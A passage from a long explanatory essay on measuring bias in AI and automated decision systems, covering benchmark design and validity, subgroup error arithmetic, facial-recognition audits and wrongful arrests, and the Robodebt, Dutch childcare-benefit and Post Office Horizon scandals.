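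In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain how social scientists measure abstract things, using the example of a company worried that its chatbot demeans people. The company starts with everything that anyone might mean by demeaning text, which they call the background concept, and then chooses an explicit definition. In their example, the definition covers three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease.

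Next, the company has to choose who will count the patterns. Sociolinguists would be good at spotting them, members of the three groups might notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, would probably cost least. The labellers need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the company must also decide which chatbot answers to label. It can then add up the counts and calculate an average per answer.

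The company excluded migrants from this measurement when it chose its three groups, and more careful counting will not include them. The definition also excludes polite insults. A chatbot that talks to disabled adults as if they were children is not counted, because it has not equated anyone with an animal. Wallach and colleagues separate the definition from the counting procedure partly so that people without technical training can object to the definition. Test-makers often don't give them one. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observed that machine-learning researchers seem to jump from a vague idea to a test, with little or no explicit definition.

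For unfairness, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, spell out what a definition has to contain. It must name the harm or benefit (b), the factors that should make no difference to it (s), and the factors that can justify different treatment (d). A system is fair if people with the same d face the same distribution of b, whatever their s:

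F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Most people could accept this formula and still disagree about what belongs in d. Fluent speech might belong in d for a radio newsreader, but it belongs in s for the bookkeeper with slow speech.

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a well-known benchmark for stereotyping. Its multiple-choice questions cover nine kinds of social bias in the United States. A question might mention a boy and a girl and ask which of them struggles with maths. In one version, the text gives no clue, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the other, the text contains the answer, and the test is whether the model picks the stereotyped child anyway. The tested models were on average up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer fitted the stereotype, and for most models the gap was over 5 points on gender.

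For questions with no clue, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped share of definite answers − 1)

Suppose a model correctly declines to choose in 900 of 1,000 questions, and in the remaining 100 picks the stereotyped person 80 times and the other person 20 times. Its bias score is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. If another model scores 0.02 on eight kinds of bias and 0.20 on disability, its average is 0.04, and a company that looks only at the average will probably think it has little to fix.

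Such a test needs more than translation to work in another country. *KoBBQ* (2023), an adaptation for South Korea, kept some items, changed the target group in others, removed the rest, and added four categories of bias that the American test lacked. Even in the United States, it is unclear how much the multiple-choice format can reveal. Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, note that Anthropic used BBQ to evaluate its Claude 3 models, although a model's multiple-choice answers do not necessarily predict what it will write in ordinary text.

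That is a question of construct validity. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the core idea is that tests of the same thing should agree (convergent validity) and tests of different things should diverge (discriminant validity). Safety tests do not always pass the second check. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that scores on AI safety benchmarks strongly correlate with general capability. A company could then report a better safety score merely because its model had become more capable.

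### How often test-makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed those and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

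About 78 per cent of the 445 papers defined what they were testing, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so only about 41 per cent of all the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About 12 per cent took all their test items from data that was easy to get, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such data. This can subtly distort results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers.

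Only 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. This is the most worrying figure for small groups, because without these methods a reader cannot tell whether a gap of a few points for a small group is real. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was only moderate, averaging 0.52 where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are rough. They also describe published research rather than companies' private tests.

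Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks and looked up the people and places named in 20 of the datasets. Men heavily outnumbered women in all the benchmarks built on Wikipedia. In a test of everyday common sense, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", while 49 contained "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The United States accounted for 56 per cent of the locations in one set of yes-or-no questions. All but one of the 30 benchmarks were entirely in English.

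Kraft and colleagues could not test whether the skew came from the people who wrote and labelled the questions. Of the 29 papers that involved human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information about them, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity.

A skewed set of questions does not prove that a model gives worse answers about women or Nigerians. One of the benchmarks takes many of its passages from reports of American football games, so most of the people in it are men, but it is meant to test reading and arithmetic. The skew matters more in a test of general knowledge, where a model could get most facts about Nigeria wrong and still score well because hardly any questions are about Nigeria.

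### A better average and a worse-off group

Adding a few Nigerian questions to the test would not solve this problem. Suppose a test has 10,000 items, and 200 of them (2 per cent) concern one group. A model gets 20 per cent of that group's items wrong and 1 per cent of the rest, for a total of 40 + 98 = 138 errors, or 1.38 per cent. A new version gets 30 per cent of the group's items wrong and 0.5 per cent of the rest, for a total of 60 + 49 = 109 errors, or 1.09 per cent. The company can truthfully say it cut errors by about a fifth, even though errors on the group's items rose by half.

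In general, the total error rate is

p × g + (1 − p) × r

where p is the group's share of the items, g is its error rate and r is everyone else's. With p at 2 per cent, a one-point change in r moves the total 49 times as much as a one-point change in g. The group's error rate in the new version could reach 44 per cent and the total would still show an improvement. Nobody has to be prejudiced for this to happen. An engineer only has to keep choosing the version with the lower total.

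One remedy is to give each group equal weight. The average of the two error rates then rises from 10.5 per cent to 15.25 per cent, so the new version looks much worse. But the smaller group's 200 items then determine half the score, which gives chance more influence on it. An increase from 40 errors to 60 in 200 items is larger than chance would usually produce. On a test of 1,000 items, the group would have only 20, and the same error rates would mean an increase from four errors to six, which is very weak evidence that the new version is worse for that group.

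### Twenty tries without a failure

A system can make no errors on a small group's items in a test and still fail that group often, so a company may wrongly conclude that it works for them. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could be. If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives a value of p close to 3/n. After 20 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 15 per cent, and it takes 300 such tries to bring that limit down to 1 per cent. The approximation breaks down for very small numbers, which require the exact formula. The FDA's 2013 guidance required two dark-skinned volunteers in an oximeter study, and for two tries without a failure the exact limit is 78 per cent.

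The tries must also be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one try than to 300.

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines several characteristics. In a test with 5,000 participants, for example, two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 combinations, with an average of 83 people in each. Adding ten first languages and whether someone is disabled makes 1,200 combinations, half of them for disabled people. If 5 per cent of participants are disabled, those 250 people can fill at most 250 of their 600 combinations, leaving at least 350 empty. The bookkeeper may well belong in one of the empty ones. A statistician could estimate her risk from people who share some of her characteristics, but only by assuming that the effects of age, language and disability combine in some simple way.

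Checking every combination can turn up differences that are due to chance, as happened with star signs in the aspirin trial. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, an auditor who checks 60 groups that do not differ should expect about three false alarms. Auditors do better to decide in advance which groups are at risk and recruit enough people from them, say 300 people with impaired speech. That costs money, and somebody must first suspect that speech matters, perhaps after a complaint like the bookkeeper's.

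### Gender Shades and the tests that followed

Researchers did include the missing group in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial facial recognition software. Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, about a fifth of whom were darker-skinned women.

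Overall, the three products were right between 88 and 94 per cent of the time. They misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up only about 4 per cent of the faces in an older American government benchmark, so an error rate of 34.7 per cent for them would have added about 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

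Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, so the audit could not show how often police software would pick out the wrong person. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a test of recognition itself, covering 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. With many algorithms, false positives, in which the software matches two different people, were between 10 and 100 times as common for some groups as for others. In one set of good-quality photographs, they were most common for West African, East African and East Asian people. Some algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the choice of training photographs mattered. A few algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

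NIST now tests new algorithms continuously and publishes false-match rates by age, sex and region of birth. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, still describes tenfold or hundredfold differences between groups. But a police force needs the figures for the algorithm and setting it uses.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the facial recognition software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. When the person searched for was not in the database, the software at one setting wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4 per cent for men and 9.9 per cent for women. An auditor who looked only at race would have missed that nearly all the false matches among Black people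 involved women. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) cites the 9.9 per cent figure as a warning about a Metropolitan Police pilot of face recognition on officers' phones in London.

Police can reduce false matches by raising the threshold for how alike two faces must be before the software suggests a match, but they then miss some true matches. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold because of the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained about losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which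 summarises coverage in *The Guardian*.

Live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, produces so few known errors that it is hard to break them down by group. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial on London's railways and got one false match, which is too few to show whether groups face different risks.

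The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and eight of the ten people were Black. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black, which nobody recorded. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18 if half of them were Black, and about one time in 600 if 30 per cent were.

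### From a wrong match to a wrongful arrest

None of these rates measures how often police arrest the wrong person. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a fast-food restaurant. He said he was over 300 miles away at the time. The key evidence against his alibi was a face match, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit against the police. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years.

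In some of these cases, police could have checked other evidence. Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and he later showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented it. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a false match, and she alleges that police in North Dakota treated the match as enough for an arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, identifies the same failure in Florida. Police are supposed to treat the software's matches as leads, but the British inspectors found that some investigators did not know this.

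The number of wrongful arrests is roughly the number of searches, times the share that produce a false match, times the share of false matches that lead to an arrest. Suspects from two groups of equal size might be searched for at very different rates, with police running 10,000 searches for one group and 2,000 for the other. If one search in a hundred produces a false match for either group, and officers arrest one in ten of the people wrongly matched, they wrongly arrest ten people from the first group and two from the second. The software would pass a test of equal error rates, although members of the first group face five times the risk of wrongful arrest.

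The choice of photographs also affects who is wrongly matched and how often. A custody database contains people whom police have arrested, so a group that police arrest more often supplies more of the faces that a search can wrongly return. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. They also found officers searching with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, which would make a laboratory's error rate a poor guide to errors in police use.

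A government deciding whether police should use the software needs to know how carefully detectives use it, even if the manufacturer can fairly say that its error rate describes only the software and that it isn't responsible for a careless detective.

The arrest cases have the opposite weakness. More than a dozen are known, but they can't be turned into a rate because nobody has a full count of the searches or of the arrests that followed. The true number of victims is probably higher. Someone who accepts a plea deal may never learn that police used the software, and a person without a good alibi or a determined lawyer may be unable to prove the mistake.

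Courts and governments have begun to respond. A federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Britain's Home Office announced plans for new safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

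### What no complainant could have seen

Dillon knew that the police had the wrong man, but many people, like the bookkeeper, do not know that a biased system has harmed them. This is the main argument for measurement. In the 1990s, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied about 3,000 mortgage applications and found that lenders had refused 28 per cent of Black and Hispanic applicants, compared with 10 per cent of white applicants. Differences in credit history, debt and other circumstances explained part of the gap, but about eight percentage points remained.

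Economists argued for years about the data and about which circumstances the researchers should have allowed for. In Truong and colleagues' terms, they were arguing about d. No refused applicant could have started that argument alone, because it depended on a law that made lenders report applicants' race and on further financial details that the Boston researchers obtained from the banks.

Studies can also show that a measure is biased, as they did with oximeters. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Removing this bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those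 selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

In defence of measurement, Wang and colleagues also write that some of the most important fairness improvements in AI have come from quantitative work such as *Gender Shades*. Good evidence for this comes from a 2019 follow-up audit, in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively. General technical progress would not easily explain that difference, but five companies are too few to show that the first audit caused it.

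The effect on legislators is harder to isolate. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder 2024) notes that witnesses cited *Gender Shades* before the US Congress. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. These decisions came about two weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, and the protests that followed probably mattered at least as much as the audits.

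In interviews with 75 technologists, Widder found that ethical concerns gained legitimacy when people presented them as objective and quantitative, while concerns rooted in personal experience often did not. His interviewees were not a random sample, and he set out to interpret their accounts rather than measure how common this was. But if he is right, companies that found numbers persuasive after complaints had failed may simply have been readier to listen to numbers, so their response does not show that the complaints were weaker evidence.

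Complaints have also sometimes led to changes. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his young daughters after facial recognition software misidentified him. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Testing the software's accuracy would not have produced that rule, because the fault was in how officers used the result.

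Wang and colleagues accept much of the criticism of benchmarks but direct it at leaderboards, which rank systems by a single score. They give the example of software that describes photographs. Some blind users want a description to include a person's apparent gender, while transgender and non-binary people may object to software guessing it. Averaging a score for guessing correctly with a score for not guessing would be useless to both groups. Wang and colleagues would report the two scores separately and let people decide which matters for a particular use.

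### Is benchmarking itself unjust?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) doubt that separate scores would be enough. They argue that benchmarking is a structural injustice, meaning that many people's ordinary and often well-intentioned actions combine to keep some groups at a disadvantage. In their account, data are expensive to collect and label, and high scores bring a company customers, prestige and trust. If a benchmark's questions are mostly about Western countries, spending money on data about other places will hardly raise the score. Developers therefore spend the money on other things, and their models serve people in those places badly, but the high score still makes the models look reliable.

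They describe the resulting harms with four of the five "faces of oppression" identified by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. They see exploitation in well-funded companies profiting from the whole field's work to improve scores. Marginalisation affects both people whom biased models misrepresent and researchers who lack the computing power to compete or who work on less common languages. Users are powerless because they have to take scores on trust and cannot contest the methods behind them. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's judgement becomes everyone's standard. Their example is Perspective API, an automated tool for rating how toxic a text is, which many researchers adopted despite its biases.

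Branford and Kraft call the injustice "avoidable", a term from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, because powerful companies could change the system but have not. They do not accuse most researchers of bad intentions.

The causal argument is the best part of Branford and Kraft's case, and the follow-up to *Gender Shades* supports it. Companies improved their products for darker-skinned women after researchers published a test that included enough of them. But this is also the best evidence for the other side, since another measurement changed the companies' behaviour. It suggests that a benchmark's influence can help a marginalised group as well as hurt it. Branford and Kraft could answer that the group had to wait for two researchers at elite institutions to take an interest.

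Their use of "oppression" covers too many different things. A small laboratory that cannot afford to compete may have a real grievance, but it differs from that of a Black woman whom police software misidentifies. Sharing prestige more fairly among researchers might eventually lead to better tests for her, or it might not help her at all. She needs a lower error rate, a careful detective and perhaps a ban on some uses.

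Branford and Kraft also rely on counting. They cite the review of 445 benchmarks and the study of 20 datasets to show that the problems are widespread, which no collection of individual complaints could have shown. This is consistent with their position, because they accept that science needs shared standards and they welcome more rigorous tests. But their reliance on counting makes it harder to treat measurement as the source of the injustice.

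Their examples of corporate misconduct don't quite establish that the injustice is avoidable either. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the partners didn't disclose this until OpenAI had announced its o3 model. Meta's former chief AI scientist said the company had "fudged" results for its Llama 4 models "a little bit". These are reasons to distrust companies' test results, but they have little to do with marginalised groups. The British police threshold is a much better example of avoidable injustice. Officials had separate error rates for each group and a setting that reduced the bias, but they went back to the old setting because the new one produced fewer leads. Testing had revealed the bias, but the people affected had no say in the decision.

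Branford and Kraft want local, repeated evaluations of particular uses, in which the people affected can deliberate and challenge decisions. Such a group might well have spotted the trouble with slow speech before the bookkeeper applied, but it could not have found an eight-point gap in mortgage refusals by comparing its members' experiences, because that takes thousands of records. Affected people could instead help write the definition while statisticians do the counting, much as Wallach and colleagues suggest. Branford and Kraft worry that institutions in such arrangements will accept only concerns that fit the existing scores. They might be right. With the software that describes photographs, for example, a company could invite transgender users to help make the guesses more accurate, even though some of them want the software to stop guessing.

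## When a person's account contradicts an official record

Sometimes a person disputes a figure that an institution holds about them. A welfare agency may calculate that a woman earned money in months when she had no job, or an accounting system may show that cash is missing from a man's shop. Institutions usually presume that the record is right and leave the person to disprove it. This is often sensible, because most records are accurate and some people lie. But the documents that could settle the dispute are often in the institution's own files or were thrown out years ago. By contrast, Dillon, whom Florida police arrested after a false face match, could offer an alibi.

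### A true figure and a false debt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme now known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. Cabinet approved it in the 2015–16 budget, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026). It was simple automation without machine learning. A computer compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the income a welfare recipient had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the two differed, Centrelink wrote to the recipient for an explanation. If she didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips, the system spread the yearly figure evenly over the period of employment, often the whole year, and treated the result as her actual earnings.

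Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight from July to December, 26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June she claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. The system divides the 26,000 dollars by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars in each. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 (the real rules were more complicated), she was entitled to the full 500 each fortnight, but only 50 on the averaged income. The system therefore bills her for 450 × 13 = 5,850 dollars that she does not owe.

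The tax office's figure was correct, because she had earned 26,000 dollars that year. But officials used this yearly total to judge what she had earned in particular fortnights, which is reliable only if earnings are steady. Many people who claim benefits do casual or seasonal work, so their earnings often vary from one fortnight to the next.

Centrelink staff used to ask employers for pay records when the figures differed, but under Robodebt the recipient had to find them. Some notices concerned work done in 2010, although Centrelink had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. One casual worker told a Senate committee that Centrelink had instructed them to guess each fortnight's earnings, that a huge debt followed, and that handing over payslips changed nothing. Other people couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's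 *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department had rules for exempting or helping vulnerable people, but it applied them inconsistently.

### Who objected to Robodebt

In January and February 2015, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services repeatedly told the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, that the plan might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging.

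Once the letters went out, recipients complained to Centrelink, to members of parliament and to newspapers. Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink compliance officer, warned senior managers in early 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. In February that year a recipient named Andie Fox published an article about her treatment, and the government gave a journalist details from her official file to rebut it.

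Terry Carney, a law professor who had heard welfare appeals for decades, ruled in five cases in 2017 that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. He could reach this conclusion from each file alone. Because the system did the same division for everybody, a sound ruling on one debt based only on averaging applied to all such debts. A survey of thousands of notices would have helped to estimate the compensation, but it wasn't needed to answer the legal question.

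The department never appealed against Carney's rulings. His decisions were private, but an appeal would have moved the cases to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public. Without an appeal, the department could cancel one person's debt and go on averaging everyone else's income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later Royal Commission, which found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The government did not renew Carney's appointment.

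Court action ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, but the department reduced her debt to zero, leaving the court little to decide. Legal Aid then took up Deanna Amato's case. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. By then the scheme had run for more than four years, and two years and eight months had passed since Carney's first ruling. As BTW Media points out, Amato's case ended by consent, so no judge heard a full trial about the scheme.

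A federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful Robodebt debts at about 1.76 billion dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, according to Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, and criticised the Ombudsman's office as an ineffective check. To establish this, her commission gathered more than 958,000 government documents (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023) that nobody disputing a single debt could have obtained.

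### What the Dutch model did and what officials did

The Dutch tax office used machine learning in its childcare benefits scandal, but much of the harm came from decisions officials made without it.

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax office checks many claims only afterwards, which makes fraud easy. A criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. After the case became public in 2013, politicians pressed the tax office even harder to catch cheats. It then treated thousands of honest parents as fraudsters. A parent who could not document a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

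*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the fullest description of the model. From 2013 the tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month staff checked the hundred highest-scoring applications by hand, though the tax office also described the rule as checking everything above 0.8, plus the next highest. Staff could hold back a payment and ask the parent for documents, but they could not see which indicators had produced the score.

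One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, although the tax office's benefits director said it could not produce a high score by itself. A foreign applicant's entitlement depends partly on living in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for that. The authority could document the model's use of nationality from March 2016, and the tax office said it went back to 2013. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped predict errors.

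Officials also used nationality outside the model. In July 2013 one official ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to look for sudden rises that might indicate organised fraud. Staff later deleted the results, so the authority could not tell how often anyone ran the count. In two fraud investigations, officials requested data on every applicant of one nationality. A separate team investigated childcare providers it suspected of organising fraud, and the tax office stopped payments to many of their customers without first examining each family's case.

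Officials, not the model, read the law to mean that a missing receipt should cost a family the whole benefit, and the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that reading until October 2019. Some families' troubles began before the model existed. If staff really checked only a hundred high-scoring applications a month, or 1,200 a year, many of the victims must have come under suspicion in some other way. A perfectly fair risk score would have spared some foreign parents an unjustified check, but any parent who was checked and lacked a receipt could still have been ruined.

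People close to the families noticed the pattern early. DutchNews.nl (2019) reported that a nursery in Almere found that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds, while a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed an official keeping records of parents with dual nationality. The data protection authority received the first warning in April 2017. In July 2017, the tax office replied that it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019, its benefits director admitted that the first statement was false and the second incomplete. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the office still held the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018.

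In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had wronged the Eindhoven agency's customers and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. Some parents who asked for their files received page after page of blacked-out text.

In a 2020 report, the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found that the tax office had processed data on nationality unlawfully in three ways. Two of these, using nationality as an indicator in the model and in the search for organised fraud, were also discriminatory. In a later decision, the authority imposed fines of 2.75 million euros for these violations. The authority also fined the finance ministry another 3.7 million euros over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with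 fraud suspect blacklist* (2022).

A parliamentary committee with a wider remit concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned a month later. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) concentrated on the model and described its use of nationality as racial profiling. Amnesty was right that a human check offers little protection when the person doing it cannot see why the model chose the case. But the committee's account explains more of the harm, because it covers what happened to families after they were selected.

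### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 because it thought the section missed the main causes of error and could be very hard to satisfy, for instance for someone using a printout from another company's machine. Parliament agreed, and the present rule took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if the defendant can show that the software may have gone wrong, the prosecution must prove that it was reliable.

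In the same period, the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon did not use machine learning. When it showed a shortfall, the subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Staff on its helpline told many callers that nobody else had the problem.

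Seema Misra, a subpostmistress in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. She said she had not stolen the money and that Horizon might be at fault. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more of the system's data, and judges refused. Days before the trial, somebody emailed a Post Office lawyer a note about a Horizon bug that had affected dozens of branches, but the defence never received it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

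Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* notes that a defendant in Misra's position can rebut the presumption only with evidence she is unlikely to have without access to the system. To get that access, she has to give the court a reason to order it, and the best reason would be the evidence she is asking for.

A court needs to know how often the record is right when it shows money missing. Prosecutors might argue instead that a system used in thousands of branches is nearly always right, which may be true but is a poor reason to convict. Suppose the software creates a false shortfall in one monthly branch account in 10,000, and subpostmasters steal from another one in 10,000. With 12,000 branches there are 144,000 monthly accounts in a year, so there will be about 14 false shortfalls and 14 thefts. The software is correct for 99.99 per cent of the accounts, but half of the people with a shortfall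 have taken nothing.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they feared prison, so no court tested the software in their cases. The Post Office also withheld what it knew about bugs. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* acknowledges that changing the rule on computer evidence would not stop a party from misleading the court. But the change would have required the Post Office to produce some proof that Horizon worked, and someone looking for that proof might have found the bugs.

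The subpostmasters made progress when they combined their cases. In December 2019, after 555 of them had sued, the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions. The law did not cover cases brought by the benefits department, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support and has been slow to review those cases, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

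Older cases are harder still, because the evidence is disappearing. Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, a program that came on floppy disks. When Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, first raised Capture, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners had to piece the details together. The Post Office nevertheless opposed the first Capture appeal. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Beamish telling the House of Lords in March 2026 that one of the people convicted had died, leaving her elderly husband to continue the fight.

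Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. It wanted any change to cover software-generated output, such as Horizon's accounts or automated fraud detection results, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. The distinction is reasonable because trials would take far longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone in a case had worked. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) proposed three levels of scrutiny and would put the burden of proof on the prosecution.

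In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament, and in March she proposed a new test requiring courts to be satisfied that challenged computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew both amendments after the minister indicated a preference for acting through court rules. In the March debate, also on Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot listed France, Germany and India as countries with stricter requirements whose criminal courts still functioned.

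Court rules may not be able to change the presumption about computers, because it comes from the common law. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) took the view in its June 2026 minutes that rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, since that is also a matter for the common law. The committee's next set of changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly came into force in October and left the presumption as it was.

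### What investigators do with a family's account

Investigators can also create a record themselves and then fit people's accounts into it. Dutch healthcare organisations must investigate any unexpected event in their care that kills or seriously harms a patient, and the law requires them to involve the patient or family. *Epistemic Injustice in Incident Investigations* (Kok, de Kam and colleagues, 2022) examines how this worked in practice. It draws on policy documents, 36 hours of observation at the national inspectorate, and 73 interviews with managers, clinicians, investigators and inspectors from hospitals, elderly care, mental health care and the inspectorate.

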